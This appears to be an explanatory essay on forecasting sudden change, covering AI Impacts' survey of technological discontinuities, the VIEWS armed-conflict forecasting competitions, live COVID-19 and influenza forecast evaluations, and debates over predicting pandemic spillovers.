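Some advances are so large that no trend would have predicted them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched history for such cases to learn how likely they are in AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100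 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found 88 jumps in 38 trends, each equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It calls a jump large if it exceeded 100 years, and robust if the researchers judged by eye that it was a clear break from the earlier trend. Only 14 jumps were both large and robust, and ten events produced them all. Another five events caused robust jumps of between ten and 100 years.

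Nuclear weapons were a jump in the energy released per unit weight of explosive equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, though they did not clearly improve the energy released per dollar. The 1858 telegraph cable was a jump of about 2,000 years in the speed of sending a message across the Atlantic. Penicillin did not produce a jump of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis. Nor did AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks the leading method in image recognition, produce one in the error rate on its test, though AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

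Whether something counts as a jump depends on which record is used. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a jump of about 350 years of progress over ships in the speed at which a military load could cross the ocean. The record for aircraft speed, which starts in 1903, shows no jump of more than ten years until 1956. Someone following aircraft speeds might have expected planes to overtake ships eventually, but the ship record alone would have given no warning. Farmer and Lafond's method can estimate when such a crossing will happen. If solar panels cost three times as much as a rival whose cost is flat, and they get 10% cheaper each year, the central forecast is that they will draw level in 11 years. But the method needs a record for the newcomer. Nuclear explosives had none before 1945, and because the airspeed record starts in 1903, it cannot show whether the first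 powered flight was itself a surprise.

### How rare are jumps?

AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends (32%), and a rate of about 0.001 such jumps per trend per year. At that rate, the chance of a jump within a decade would be about 1% for a given trend and about 18% for at least one of twenty unrelated trends.

AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so it describes its figures as a loose upper bound. It began with about ninety suggestions, according to its 2019 methods page, and many of them were answers to questions it had posted on Facebook and Quora. People answering such questions are more likely to think of technologies known for sudden change, such as the telegraph, than of products like beer. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count posted on the forum LessWrong, found a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies. The post's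 rough guess is that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would make the share 8%.

The yearly rate has the opposite problem, because some of the records go back thousands of years and long stretches of poor data pull the average down. AI Impacts also reports that 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. If that figure applied to a field that sets ten new records a year, the chance of a jump in a single year would be about 13%, compared with 0.1% under the yearly rate. Neither figure is clearly right for a modern, fast-moving field.

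The number of jumps also depends on the curve used. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships shows eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress assuming steady growth, but none with a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. The kind of measure also makes a large difference. Jumps appeared in 13 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the height of a building, but in only two of the six that tracked how well a product did its main job. This is perhaps because a rich patron can decide to build a tower twice as tall as any other more easily than someone can make a cotton gin twice as good.

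The study is decent evidence that large jumps happen and that most trends go a long time without one. It is weak evidence for any particular probability, and it can't be used to predict when the next jump will come. Its measure of a jump also works poorly for technologies that improve quickly. If performance doubles every year, a jump equal to ten years of progress would be a thousandfold gain at once, so a smaller advance could prove every forecast wrong and still not count. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, recommends that those who track AI build monitoring that can detect breaks in a trend as well as extrapolate it.

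## Competitions that scored forecasts of armed conflict against later events

Nearly all the results so far come from back-tests, but conflict researchers have also run two competitions in which teams submitted forecasts before the events happened. The organisers were the team behind the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), based at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University.

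### How VIEWS makes its forecasts

Every month VIEWS forecasts how many people will die in fighting that involves a government, up to three years ahead. By the time of the second competition it covered every country and, in Africa and the Middle East, about 13,000 grid cells roughly 55 km across. Some governments and international organisations include its forecasts in their own warning systems.

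VIEWS combines the forecasts of many separate models. *From newswire to nexus* (Croicu and von der Maase, 2025) sorts conflict models into three families, based on whether they use slow-changing conditions such as poverty, past violence in a place and its neighbours, or the news. VIEWS draws on all three but, according to the paper, still struggles to predict onsets, escalations and endings.

A common way to combine models is to give more weight to those with smaller past errors. If one model's average error was 40 deaths and another's was 60, they would get weights of 60% and 40%. The organisers of the first competition combined its entries using a rule of this kind. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but it doesn't help when every model has missed the same outbreak, because the average of forecasts near zero is also near zero.

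The range of data in VIEWS may also matter less than expected. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* reports that a single model using only past violence ranked places by risk better than the 2020 version of VIEWS, which also used data such as geography and protests.

### The first competition: changes in deaths

*Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (2022) explains that existing systems had become good at predicting where conflict would be present, largely because conflict tends to recur, but missed sharp rises and falls. The organisers therefore asked for forecasts of change. Fifteen teams used data up to August 2020 to forecast each month from October 2020 to March 2021 for African countries, grid cells or both. They had to submit these forecasts by 30 September 2020, and they also supplied back-tests for 2017 to 2019.

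With $Y_t$ for deaths in month $t$, and a forecast made $s$ months ahead, the target was

$$\ln(Y_t+1)-\ln(Y_{t-s}+1)$$

On this scale, a rise from 100 deaths to 270 counts about as much as a rise from 1,000 to 2,700. A rise from 0 to 10 counts as 2.4, and a rise from 10 to 100 as 2.2. The independent scoring committee objected that the scale mixes onset with escalation, so a good score doesn't show which of the two a model can predict.

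The best country-level entry had an average squared error of 0.656, which means its forecasts were typically off by a factor of a little over two. That average includes many quiet countries, where small errors are easy. Mueller and Rauh's entry came second with 0.732, using a method based on the news approach that had helped with long-peaceful countries in back-tests. All the country-level entries beat the organisers' benchmark, a random forest with more than 400 inputs.

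Whether the competition entries beat a forecast of no change depends on how they are scored. According to Hegre and colleagues, "no change" beat most entries on common measures, and even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in previously peaceful places. On one measure, which adds a penalty for getting the direction wrong to the absolute error, "no change" beat every country-level entry. A forecaster minimises expected absolute error by predicting the median outcome, which is "no change" in a country where deaths will probably stay at zero, even if there is a small risk of many deaths. The scoring committee set aside the measure with the direction penalty because it favoured "no change" too much. It ranked the entries by squared error instead and concluded that some were better than "no change".

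The war in Ethiopia's Tigray region began in November 2020, about five weeks after the submission deadline. The country-level forecasts did worst in February 2021, when violence in Tigray escalated abruptly. Fighting also intensified in Mali that month and subsided in Mozambique, and Ethiopia, Mali and Mozambique largely determined the scores. In October 2020, most country-level models missed an outbreak in Tanzania, where militants had crossed the border from Mozambique. This was an onset for Tanzania, but also the spread of a war the models already had data on.

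The organisers compared errors on rises, falls and months with little change, and found that the entries predicted rises better than falls. They did not separate new outbreaks from escalations of existing wars. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* reports that the combined forecast was significantly better than the average entry, though the best individual entries beat it.

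The entries ranked much the same in the live months as in the back-tests, which suggests that back-tests are a reasonable way to choose between models. But the organisers' benchmark did much worse live than in the back-test. The live test was also very short, at six months. Live forecasts for seven months ahead were more accurate than those for two months ahead, the opposite of the back-test result, and the organisers put this down to chance.

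### The second competition: a range of possible outcomes

The 2023/24 challenge asked teams to forecast the number of deaths itself, as a probability distribution. Thirteen teams entered about two dozen models. For each country or cell and each month from July 2024 to June 2025, a team could submit up to 1,000 sample values. To express a 1% chance of 120 deaths in a peaceful country, it would submit 990 zeros and ten values of 120. The forecasts covered three to 14 months beyond the last available data. PRIO published them all online and planned to score them monthly from August 2024.

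The entries ranged from simple curves fitted to a country's past death counts to neural networks of the type used in language models. In the summaries collected by Hegre and colleagues, one team said its simple model was unable, by construction, to predict the outbreak of conflict, and another said its simple model was likewise unable to predict changes in trend.

The main score was the CRPS, which gives little credit for forecasting a small risk of onset. The secondary score, a modified logarithmic score, gives more. It sorts death counts into eleven bands, from zero to more than 1,000, and adds one imaginary sample to each band, so that the penalty for a forecast with no samples in the correct band is 6.9 points instead of infinite. If a country's true chance of 120 deaths is 1%, the correct forecast does 18% better on average than a forecast of zero on the logarithmic score, but only 1%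 better on the CRPS.

The organisers also scored simple baselines on past years. The table shows the CRPS for countries, in deaths, where lower is better.

| Year | No deaths anywhere | Same as the last month of data | Country's last 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24 | 20 | 14 |
| 2019 | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| 2020 | 32 | 24 | 21 |
| 2021 | 87 | 86 | 77 |
| 2022 | 121 | 131 | 124 |
| 2023 | 54 | 679 | 50 |
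| Average | 57 | 158 | 49 |

The twelve-month baseline was the best on average and beat a forecast of peace everywhere by 13%. On the grid, where 99% of cell-months have no deaths, the best history-based baseline only tied with that forecast.

The "last month" baseline's error of 679 in 2023 is the largest in the table. New wars can't explain it, although Hegre and colleagues attribute the baseline's poor results from 2021 to 2023 to such wars. Forecasting too few deaths can't produce a larger error than forecasting zero, which scored 54. The baseline must therefore have forecast more than 100,000 deaths a month worldwide that never happened, almost certainly most of them in Ethiopia. The data for the 2023 forecasts ended in October 2022, when the Tigray war was extremely deadly, and the two sides signed a truce on 2 November. The baseline repeated October's death toll for every month of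 2023, so the largest error in six years of tests came from failing to predict the end of a war.

### The live year

PRIO reported in February 2025 that one of its own baselines, called Conflictology, was leading the live rankings for both countries and grid cells. Conflictology is the history-based method in the last column of the table, and it resembles forecasting the weather from what is usual for the place. Two statistical models were close behind it for countries, one of which treats each country as moving between a few states of conflict. For grid cells, tree-based models from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich came closest.

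If a country has had no deaths for twelve months, Conflictology gives a 100% probability of no deaths in every month of the forecast. At country level, the method leading halfway through the live year therefore can't predict an outbreak in a country at peace. Other entries could in principle, but any skill they had at it didn't improve their main score enough to put them ahead.

The organisers planned a full evaluation for autumn 2025, but nobody seems to have published separate live scores for new outbreaks, sudden escalations and continuing wars. The year had several sudden escalations, including the offensive that overthrew Syrian president Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025.

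A few large wars strongly affect the overall score. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), a paper on another forecasting model, gives conflict death counts for August 2024 to July 2025, which includes eleven of the competition's twelve months. In that period, 77 countries had at least one conflict death. Ukraine had 57,166, more than three times as many as the next highest, Israel and the Palestinian territories, with 17,427. A forecast 10% too low for Ukraine would have been wrong by about 480 deaths a month. That would have added as much to the CRPS as missing nearly five new conflicts that each killed 100 people that month.

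One year's scores aren't enough to determine which model is best. The twelve-month baseline scored 9 in 2019 and 124 in 2022 with the same method. Nine of the ten largest errors in the organisers' baseline tests were in Ethiopia or Ukraine. A model could win in a given year mainly because its usual forecast happened to fit one of those wars.

### ShapeFinder: matching new patterns to old ones

Schincariol's method in *The geometry of conflict*, ShapeFinder, groups nearby cells that had deaths in the past twelve months into "active zones". It then turns each zone's year of fighting into a three-dimensional shape, with two dimensions for the map and one for time. It rescales every shape to the same size, so a year of fighting in a small area can match sixteen months in a larger one.

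ShapeFinder then searches the records for Africa and the Middle East since 1989 for similar shapes. It measures similarity by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to rearrange one pattern of deaths into another, where work is the share of deaths moved times the distance. If half the deaths in one pattern have to move a fifth of the way across the cube to match another, the distance is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is within the limit of 0.15. The number of active cells must also agree to within about 5%. Finally, it groups the matches by what happened next and forecasts the average of the largest group. If violence faded after two of three matches and surged after the third, it forecasts fading.

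Schincariol tested ShapeFinder on four half-years in 2022 and 2023, with 111 active zones. It had a smaller error than VIEWS in more than 62% of cells, and VIEWS's error in the total deaths for a zone was typically about twice as large. Most of the gain came from zones where VIEWS forecast too many deaths. Where deaths in the next six months were more than three times the previous year's total, both models forecast far too few. ShapeFinder probably misses these surges in part because it chooses the most common sequel, which is seldom a surge.

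The comparison also gives ShapeFinder two advantages. VIEWS forecast live, while Schincariol made ShapeFinder's forecasts afterwards, although he set its parameters on data from before the test. VIEWS was also designed to forecast up to 36 months ahead, and Schincariol accepts that a version designed for six months might do much better.

ShapeFinder can forecast deaths in a cell that has been quiet if the cell is inside a zone, but it always forecasts zero outside the zones, a limit that Schincariol acknowledges. In a check on 2013 to 2023, more than 90% of the deaths in the following six months fell inside the zones, but about a quarter of the cells with deaths were outside them. Coverage was much worse in late 2020 because of the Tigray war. Outside the zones, ShapeFinder and VIEWS had nearly the same errors, so VIEWS must also have forecast very few deaths there, even though it has the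 data to forecast more.

### Separate models and separate scores

Schincariol proposes a hurdle model as a remedy. The first part estimates the chance that anyone will die in a given place and month, and the second estimates how many will die if anyone does. The second part learns only from months with deaths, so the many zeros don't pull its forecasts down. If the first part gives a 4% chance, 40 of the 1,000 samples come from the second part and the other 960 are zeros.

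*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models in the Munich team's competition entry usually beat baselines based on conflict history, though by small margins. When the team ranked the models country by country, its own did better than the baselines where there was violence and worse where there was none. A hurdle model gives every place some chance of deaths, so until war breaks out in a peaceful country, it scores slightly worse each month than a forecast of zero.

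At least two other teams also entered hurdle models, so the first half of the remedy already exists. But the competition still scored each forecast as a whole, without the separate reward for predicting onsets that Schincariol wants for quiet zones.

It is hard to decide how large that reward should be. Suppose a correct warning earns $B$ points and a false alarm loses one. A forecaster then gains on average by warning whenever the chance of an onset is above $1/(B+1)$. With a reward of 100, the cutoff is about 1%, five times the monthly base rate in countries that have been at peace for ten years. With a reward of 500, a forecaster gains on average by warning about all of these countries every month. The reward therefore has to reflect how many false alarms users of the warnings can tolerate. A logarithmic score calculated only for quiet places would remove the need to choose a reward, because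 forecasters would do best by giving their true probabilities.

Onsets in quiet places are so rare that, with either score, it would take many years of live forecasts to tell a good model from one that did well by chance.

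## Live forecasts of epidemics and the search for the next pandemic

COVID-19 tested live forecasts far more often than war does, because every American state went through several waves, each with its own start and peak. Forecasting teams recorded their predictions every week, so researchers can compare how accurate the predictions were at these turning points and between them.

### Case forecasts in the United States

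The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which worked with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), began collecting forecasts of deaths in April 2020 and of reported cases that July. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated about 9.7 million of the case forecasts. These forecasts covered the country, its states and more than 3,000 counties, one to four weeks ahead, up to December 2021.

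The naive baseline predicted that weekly cases would stay at last week's level, with a range based on past changes in the counts. Only 7 of 22 teams beat it at state level, and 11 did at national level. According to the paper's abstract, most case forecasts beat the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

Most teams' ranges were also too narrow. Only one team had 95% ranges that contained the outcome at least 90% of the time for counties, states and the country, and the worst team's ranges contained it 23% of the time. The best team stopped submitting in June 2021, so its record doesn't cover the Delta and Omicron waves.

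The Hub also published an ensemble forecast, the median of all the teams' forecasts at each probability level. It was among the most accurate, but it failed when cases rose quickly. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, its 95% ranges for the following week contained the outcome in fewer than half of the states and territories. Coverage fell below 50% again as the Delta and Omicron waves grew. In the last ensemble forecasts the CDC posted, in December 2021, reported cases fell outside the 95% range in most places at every horizon. The CDC then stopped posting case forecasts because of these repeated failures.

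A forecast of no change can beat a team that correctly predicts a rise if the team is too confident. Suppose a state has 100,000 cases this week and 140,000 next week. The baseline predicts 100,000, with a 95% range of 60,000 to 140,000. A team predicts 110,000, with a range of 100,000 to 120,000. The team's central forecast is closer, but the top of its range is 20,000 below the actual count. With the 95% range as the only interval, the weighted interval score, where lower is better, is about 14,700 for the baseline and 23,700 for the team. Lopez and colleagues found that wider ranges were the only reason the baseline beat most teams when cases were rising or falling.

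### Sorting weeks by phase

To see when forecasts failed, Lopez and colleagues classified the weeks in each state by the estimated reproduction number. A week counted as increasing if there was a 90% probability that this number was above 1, and as decreasing if there was a 90% probability that it was below 1. The weeks between an increase and a decrease were a peak, and those between a decrease and an increase were a low point. If the number dipped briefly between two periods of increase, those weeks still counted as increasing.

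They then estimated each team's typical score in each phase, adjusting for the number of cases and the forecast horizon. Most teams did better than the baseline's average over all phases at peaks and low points, and worse when cases were rising or falling. The teams generally predicted too few cases during increases and too many during decreases.

Teams also had trouble predicting the direction of change. Lopez and colleagues counted a forecast as predicting a rise if it gave at least a 75% chance of one. Such forecasts were most common for peak weeks, when growth was ending. Most forecasts for weeks of increase did not reach the 75% threshold.

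This analysis depends on hindsight, because nobody can identify a peak until cases have fallen. Scoring only the weeks when cases surged would also reward a forecaster who predicted a surge every week. In *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2022) warn about this kind of after-the-fact selection. Lopez and colleagues reduce the problem by reporting all four phases, since a forecaster who always predicted a surge would do badly in the other three.

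### Deaths, hospital admissions and other countries

Forecasts of deaths were more reliable than forecasts of cases. Most of the American teams that forecast deaths beat the baseline, and the ensemble's ranges contained the actual number of deaths more often than the actual number of cases. People who die of COVID-19 usually die weeks after infection, so forecasters can see cases rise before deaths do. Case forecasters had no comparably clear early signal.

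Forecasters in Europe had a similar experience. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a year of forecasts for 32 countries, starting in March 2021. The table gives the ensemble's score relative to the baseline's, and a value below 1 means the ensemble did better. The European figures are medians across countries, and the German and Polish ones come from the average scores that Bracher and colleagues report for twelve weeks in early 2021.

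| Ensemble score relative to baseline | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 32 European countries, one week ahead | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 32 European countries, four weeks ahead | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Germany, two weeks ahead | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Poland, two weeks ahead | 0.72 | 0.50 |

German deaths fell steadily for most of those twelve weeks, which made them easier to forecast. But in forecasts two weeks ahead, a second baseline that continued the recent trend scored more than twice as badly as the ensemble, so the ensemble did more than extend the decline.

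The advantage over the baseline shrank faster for cases partly because COVID-19 usually passes from one person to the next in less than a week, so a four-week forecast covers at least four rounds of infection. If forecasters expect each infected person to infect one other and the true figure is 1.3, cases will be 1.3 times the forecast after one round and almost three times after four. Sherratt and colleagues add that death reports contain fewer errors than case reports, and deaths follow infections after varying delays, which smooths out sudden changes.

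Influenza is a useful comparison because it causes an epidemic almost every winter. Since 2013 the CDC has run FluSight, in which teams forecast the coming weeks of the flu season. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) assessed its forecasts of weekly hospital admissions. Six of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season, and 12 of 18 did in the second. The next table shows how often the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the actual admissions for each state.

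| Season and horizon | Average over the season | Worst week |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22, one week ahead | 89% | 75% |
| 2021–22, four weeks ahead | 83% | 62% |
| 2022–23, one week ahead | 86% | 29% |
| 2022–23, four weeks ahead | 78% | 15% |

The second season began unusually early and rose steeply to a peak of 26,600 weekly admissions in early December 2022. One-week coverage was worst in November, during that rise. Although coverage averaged 86%, the forecasts helped hospitals little when they most needed to plan. Only one model, which used human judgement, kept its coverage above 80% from October to January. It hadn't submitted enough forecasts for the main evaluation, and one good autumn is weak evidence that people do better than models.

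Later European forecasts had a milder version of the same problem. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) evaluates forecasts of flu-like illness and other acute respiratory infections in 26 countries over two winters. The ensemble beat the baseline in most countries, but its prediction ranges were generally somewhat too narrow.

### Australia's waves

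In *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026) evaluated about 100,000 forecasts that they and other researchers had made for the Australian government between July 2020 and December 2022. Up to four teams forecast daily cases in each state and territory for the next 28 days. The typical relative error was almost three times as large in the fourth week as in the first.

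The ensemble tended to predict too few cases at the start of a wave and too many around its peak. This can be consistent with the American finding that forecasts did relatively well at peaks, because the two studies sorted forecasts differently. Lopez and colleagues sorted them by the week a team was forecasting, and Moss and colleagues by the week in which a team made the forecast. A team that extends the trend during a rise can come close to the peak itself and then badly overestimate the weeks after it.

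Coverage was best in 2020 and 2021, when Australia was trying to stop local transmission. Case counts were low, and over the whole study nearly half of the daily counts were zero. As in long-peaceful countries, a forecast of zero was usually right. The largest failure came in the summer of 2021–22, when Australia reopened as the first Omicron wave arrived. The ensemble missed the size of the surge and then predicted peaks about two weeks late. Moss and colleagues attribute this partly to models that overestimated how well vaccines would protect against Omicron, and partly to school holidays and rapid changes in how many infected people got tested.

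Some of the forecasts also influenced policy, which can make a good forecast look wrong. When the gap between a forecast and the outcome matched the likely effect of a policy, Moss and colleagues counted the forecast as a success. That is reasonable, but it could lead them to score forecasts too generously, especially as they were judging their own work.

### Measuring the cause of a wave

Temfack and Wyse's simulated surge was impossible to foresee because nothing in the case counts changed before it. Real waves are sometimes preceded by signs that don't appear in total case counts. When a new variant of a virus spreads faster than the old one, cases of the new variant can grow while the total falls. For example, cases of the old variant might fall by 20% a week while cases of the new one double.

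| Week | Old variant | New variant | Total cases | New variant's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 101,000 | 1% |
| 1 | 80,000 | 2,000 | 82,000 | 2% |
| 2 | 64,000 | 4,000 | 68,000 | 6% |
| 3 | 51,000 | 8,000 | 59,000 | 14% |
| 4 | 41,000 | 16,000 | 57,000 | 28% |
| 5 | 33,000 | 32,000 | 65,000 | 49% |
| 6 | 26,000 | 64,000 | 90,000 | 71% |

The total case count would look encouraging until week 5, but a forecaster with genetic sequences from a sample of cases could see the new variant's share more than doubling each week and predict the reversal by week 3.

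In early 2021, the Alpha variant spread in Germany while total cases fell. Most models missed the rebound in late February. From 1 March, two teams accounted for two variants in their models, and both were among the first to forecast an increase. The forecasts from one of these models went from the most optimistic of all to the most pessimistic.

One other model had already forecast an upturn on 15 February. It extended the trend in each county, so it could pick up growth in a few places before the national total began to rise. But earlier that winter it had also forecast upturns that never came. Over the twelve weeks, its average score for German cases was worse than the no-change baseline's.

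Srivastava (2022), in *The Variations of SIkJalpha Model for COVID-19 Forecasting and Scenario Projections*, describes a model from the University of Southern California that forecast each variant separately. It was one of the few to beat the baseline both nationally and at state level in the American evaluation. It assumes that, over a few months,

$$\log\frac{\text{new cases of variant } i}{\text{new cases of the reference variant}}=s_i t+c_i$$

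where $s_i$ is variant $i$'s growth advantage and $t$ is time. In the example above, the ratio of new to old rises 2.5-fold each week, so $s_i$ is about 0.92 a week. The model estimates the advantage from two or three months of sequences and uses it to forecast each variant's cases.

Before the Omicron surge, this model correctly predicted a rise in California but greatly overstated its size. A small error in the growth rate can cause such an overestimate. In the example, a forecaster in week 3 who thought the new variant was growing 2.5-fold a week, when it was doubling, would predict 151,000 cases in week 6 instead of 90,000. Srivastava suggests that sparse data on variants in individual states contributed to the errors. Sequencing results also arrived one or two weeks late.

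Standard scores can penalize a forecaster for a warning like this. A forecast of 57,000 cases for week 6, which misses the surge completely, would be wrong by 33,000, while the forecast of 151,000 would be wrong by 61,000. A hospital manager might still have preferred the higher forecast.

The clearest success came in Australia. Forecasts issued on 11 June 2022 predicted falling cases in every state and territory. On 16 June the researchers received genetic data from New South Wales and used them to estimate how much faster the BA.5 version of Omicron was spreading than earlier versions. Their next forecasts predicted rising cases everywhere, although reported cases were not yet rising. Cases began to rise later that month and peaked in July. The forecasters chose this single example themselves, so it doesn't show how often variant data would raise a false alarm.

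A known change in policy can play the same role. In Poland, two teams correctly forecast the peak of early April 2021, while most others expected cases to keep rising. The two teams had anticipated the new restrictions of 27 March and accounted for seasonal effects. In Germany, the next peak came too early for new national restrictions to explain it, and its causes remain poorly understood.

Early signals also fail when their link to the outcome changes. Srivastava's model assumed that hospital admissions followed reported cases by at least a week, but in most weeks reporting delays had erased that lag. Its US hospital forecasts were poor until he removed the assumption in February 2022.

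Variant data made some waves predictable a few weeks ahead, but only once the variant was already spreading. No model forecast when or where a variant like Omicron would appear.

### Where new diseases come from

Most pandemics begin with a virus or other pathogen that normally infects animals. Its jump to a new host species is called a spillover. Gurley and Plowright (2025) note in *A Roadmap of Primary Pandemic Prevention Through Spillover Investigation* that the vast majority of spillovers never lead to an outbreak. Even a virus that could cause a pandemic may disappear by chance. If each infected person infects 1.5 others on average, and the number varies randomly around that average, a chain that starts with one person dies out about 42% of the time. It dies out more often if a few people cause most of the infections.

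Animals that carry dangerous viruses often look healthy, so veterinarians can't find these viruses just by watching for sick animals. *Evolution of pathogen tolerance and emerging infections* (Seal, Dharmarajan and Khan, 2021) reports that bats and rodents harbour more than 60% of the known pathogens that pass from animals to people. Egyptian fruit bats can stay infected with the deadly Marburg virus for seven months with little or no illness.

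Hotspot maps are one attempt to predict spillovers. Researchers look for features that the sites of past spillovers share, such as climate or forest loss, and combine them with maps of where people live near the animals that carry the pathogen. In 2014, David Pigott and colleagues mapped where Ebola could pass from animals to people, an area that covered 22 countries and was home to about 22 million people.

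Like the slow-changing variables in civil war models, a hotspot map can rank places by their vulnerability but doesn't show when an outbreak will start. It is also very hard to test because pandemics are rare. Not counting HIV, which spread over decades, there have been five since 1918, four of influenza and one of COVID-19. At about one every twenty years, a researcher would not see enough pandemics in a career to tell whether a map of pandemic risk was better than a rough guess.

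Virus discovery is the other main approach. The US Agency for International Development started the PREDICT programme in 2009 to find animal viruses that might threaten people. Over ten years it spent about $200 million, trained laboratory staff in dozens of countries and found nearly a thousand new viruses. Its funding ran out around September 2019, shortly before COVID-19 emerged. Some of PREDICT's leaders had proposed a successor, the Global Virome Project, which aimed to raise $1.2 billion over ten years. Its planners estimated that mammals and birds carry about 1.7 million undiscovered viruses of the relevant kinds, and that between 630,000 and 830,000 of these might be able to infect people.

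### Prediction or surveillance?

In June 2018 the virologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen criticised this project in a *Nature* article, "Pandemics: spend on surveillance, not prediction". They argued that a catalogue of viruses would not reveal which ones could spread between people. Very few viruses have ever caused an epidemic, so there are too few examples to learn from, and many viruses evolve so fast that the catalogue would soon be out of date. They recommended watching people instead, especially those who live or work close to animals, and quickly sequencing any unusual infection.

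Predicting which virus will cause a pandemic runs into the same rarity problem as forecasting civil wars. Suppose 700,000 animal viruses can infect people and ten of them would cause a pandemic if they got the chance. A laboratory test that caught all ten and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the others would produce about 710 warnings, and 1.4% of them would be right. No existing test is nearly that accurate.

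The history of influenza supports the critics. Scientists monitor the virus in animals more closely than almost any other, yet *Viral factors in influenza pandemic risk assessment* (2016) points out that nobody had ever identified a pandemic strain, in animals or in the first human cases, before its pandemic began.

Supporters of virus discovery reply that it costs little compared with the damage a pandemic does. *Relevance of national, regional and global virome projects on pandemics prediction* compares the project's $1.2 billion cost with the $2.7 billion spent on the Human Genome Project. If a pandemic costs $10 trillion, the project would pay for itself by lowering the chance of one by about one in 8,000, but its critics doubt that a catalogue of viruses would do even that. The paper also calls the 2018 slogan outdated because the US National Science Foundation launched a programme on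 pandemic prediction in 2021. This argument is weak, since a decision to fund research doesn't show that the research will succeed.

A better argument for discovery is that it could speed up the response. Vaccine designers began work within days of the COVID-19 virus's genome being published in January 2020, partly because earlier research on related coronaviruses had shown which protein to target. However, much of that research was on SARS and MERS, which had already infected people, so it also fits the critics' advice to focus on viruses that have reached humans.

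*Mitigating Future Respiratory Virus Pandemics*, a 2021 review, makes a similar case for testing people who work with animals. Finding an animal virus in a farm worker's nose or throat shows that it poses some risk to humans, and is far stronger evidence than a viral sequence from a bat.

Gurley and Plowright agree that hotspot models and virus discovery have not produced "actionable public health data". But they also think that most pandemic plans start too late, after a pathogen has begun to spread between people. They want scientists from several fields to investigate every known spillover quickly, to find out why it happened and prevent the next one.

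Their best example is Hendra virus in Australia, which passes from bats to horses and sometimes to people, whom it often kills. Investigators noticed that bats near the infected horses were eating unripe figs and other poor food. Long-term studies showed that climate swings and forest loss had caused food shortages. These shortages pushed bats into farmland, where they shed the virus near horses. Spillovers did not occur when the remaining forest flowered and the bats had enough to eat.

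This gives some warning of an onset, because ecologists can observe a food shortage before any horse falls ill. In 2023 Peggy Eby and colleagues reported that models built on these links correctly identified which of 25 years had clusters of spillovers. The researchers had learned the pattern from those same years, so forecasts of future years would be a stronger test. The work also took decades and covers a single virus in part of one country.

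Preventing an outbreak doesn't always require a forecast. In Bangladesh, people caught Nipah virus by drinking raw date palm sap that bats had contaminated as it dripped into collecting pots. Simple covers keep the bats away from the sap, even if no one can predict when a bat will be infectious.

### What early detection achieved

The timing of the COVID-19 pandemic was more surprising than its type. *Amesh Adalja* (2020), an interview with a pandemic specialist at Johns Hopkins University, describes a report he led in 2018. The report covered coronaviruses and recommended better surveillance of human infections with the class of respiratory viruses that includes them. In October 2019, his centre helped run an exercise about an imaginary coronavirus pandemic. Neither the report nor the exercise was a forecast that a real one would begin within weeks.

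Detection systems at the end of 2019 picked up reports quickly but gave no warning before doctors did. Doctors in Wuhan raised the alarm about unusual pneumonia in the last week of December. On 30 December, urgent notices from the city's health commission leaked online. ProMED, a network that circulates outbreak reports by email, and HealthMap, which scans online news automatically, both issued alerts that day. BlueDot, a Canadian company that combines news scanning with flight data, warned its clients on 31 December. Genetic studies later estimated that the first person caught the virus between mid-October and mid-November, so it had been spreading for at least six weeks by then.

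Predicting where the virus would spread next was much easier. BlueDot's founder and colleagues used airline data to rank the cities that received the most travellers from Wuhan, and Bangkok came first. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January 2020, and Japan followed within days. The ranking was published the day after the Thai case, so it was not strictly a live forecast of that case, but the method needed only information available before the outbreak.

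Surveillance worked better for Omicron. Scientists in Botswana and South Africa found the variant by sequencing samples from patients, and South Africa reported it to the World Health Organization on 24 November 2021. Other countries had several weeks' notice of their own Omicron waves, so models with variant data could predict them. Within days of the report, however, many governments banned flights from southern Africa.

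Gurley and Plowright warn that this kind of response discourages countries from reporting outbreaks, because they may face travel bans or trade embargoes. Poor countries also have little money for tests that would identify a rare virus. For both reasons many spillovers go unrecorded, so nobody knows the base rate that a good forecast would need.

Wealthy countries also miss the start of outbreaks. American authorities confirmed H5N1 bird flu in dairy cattle in March 2024, but genetic evidence indicates that the virus had entered the herds months earlier. How it got there remains unresolved.

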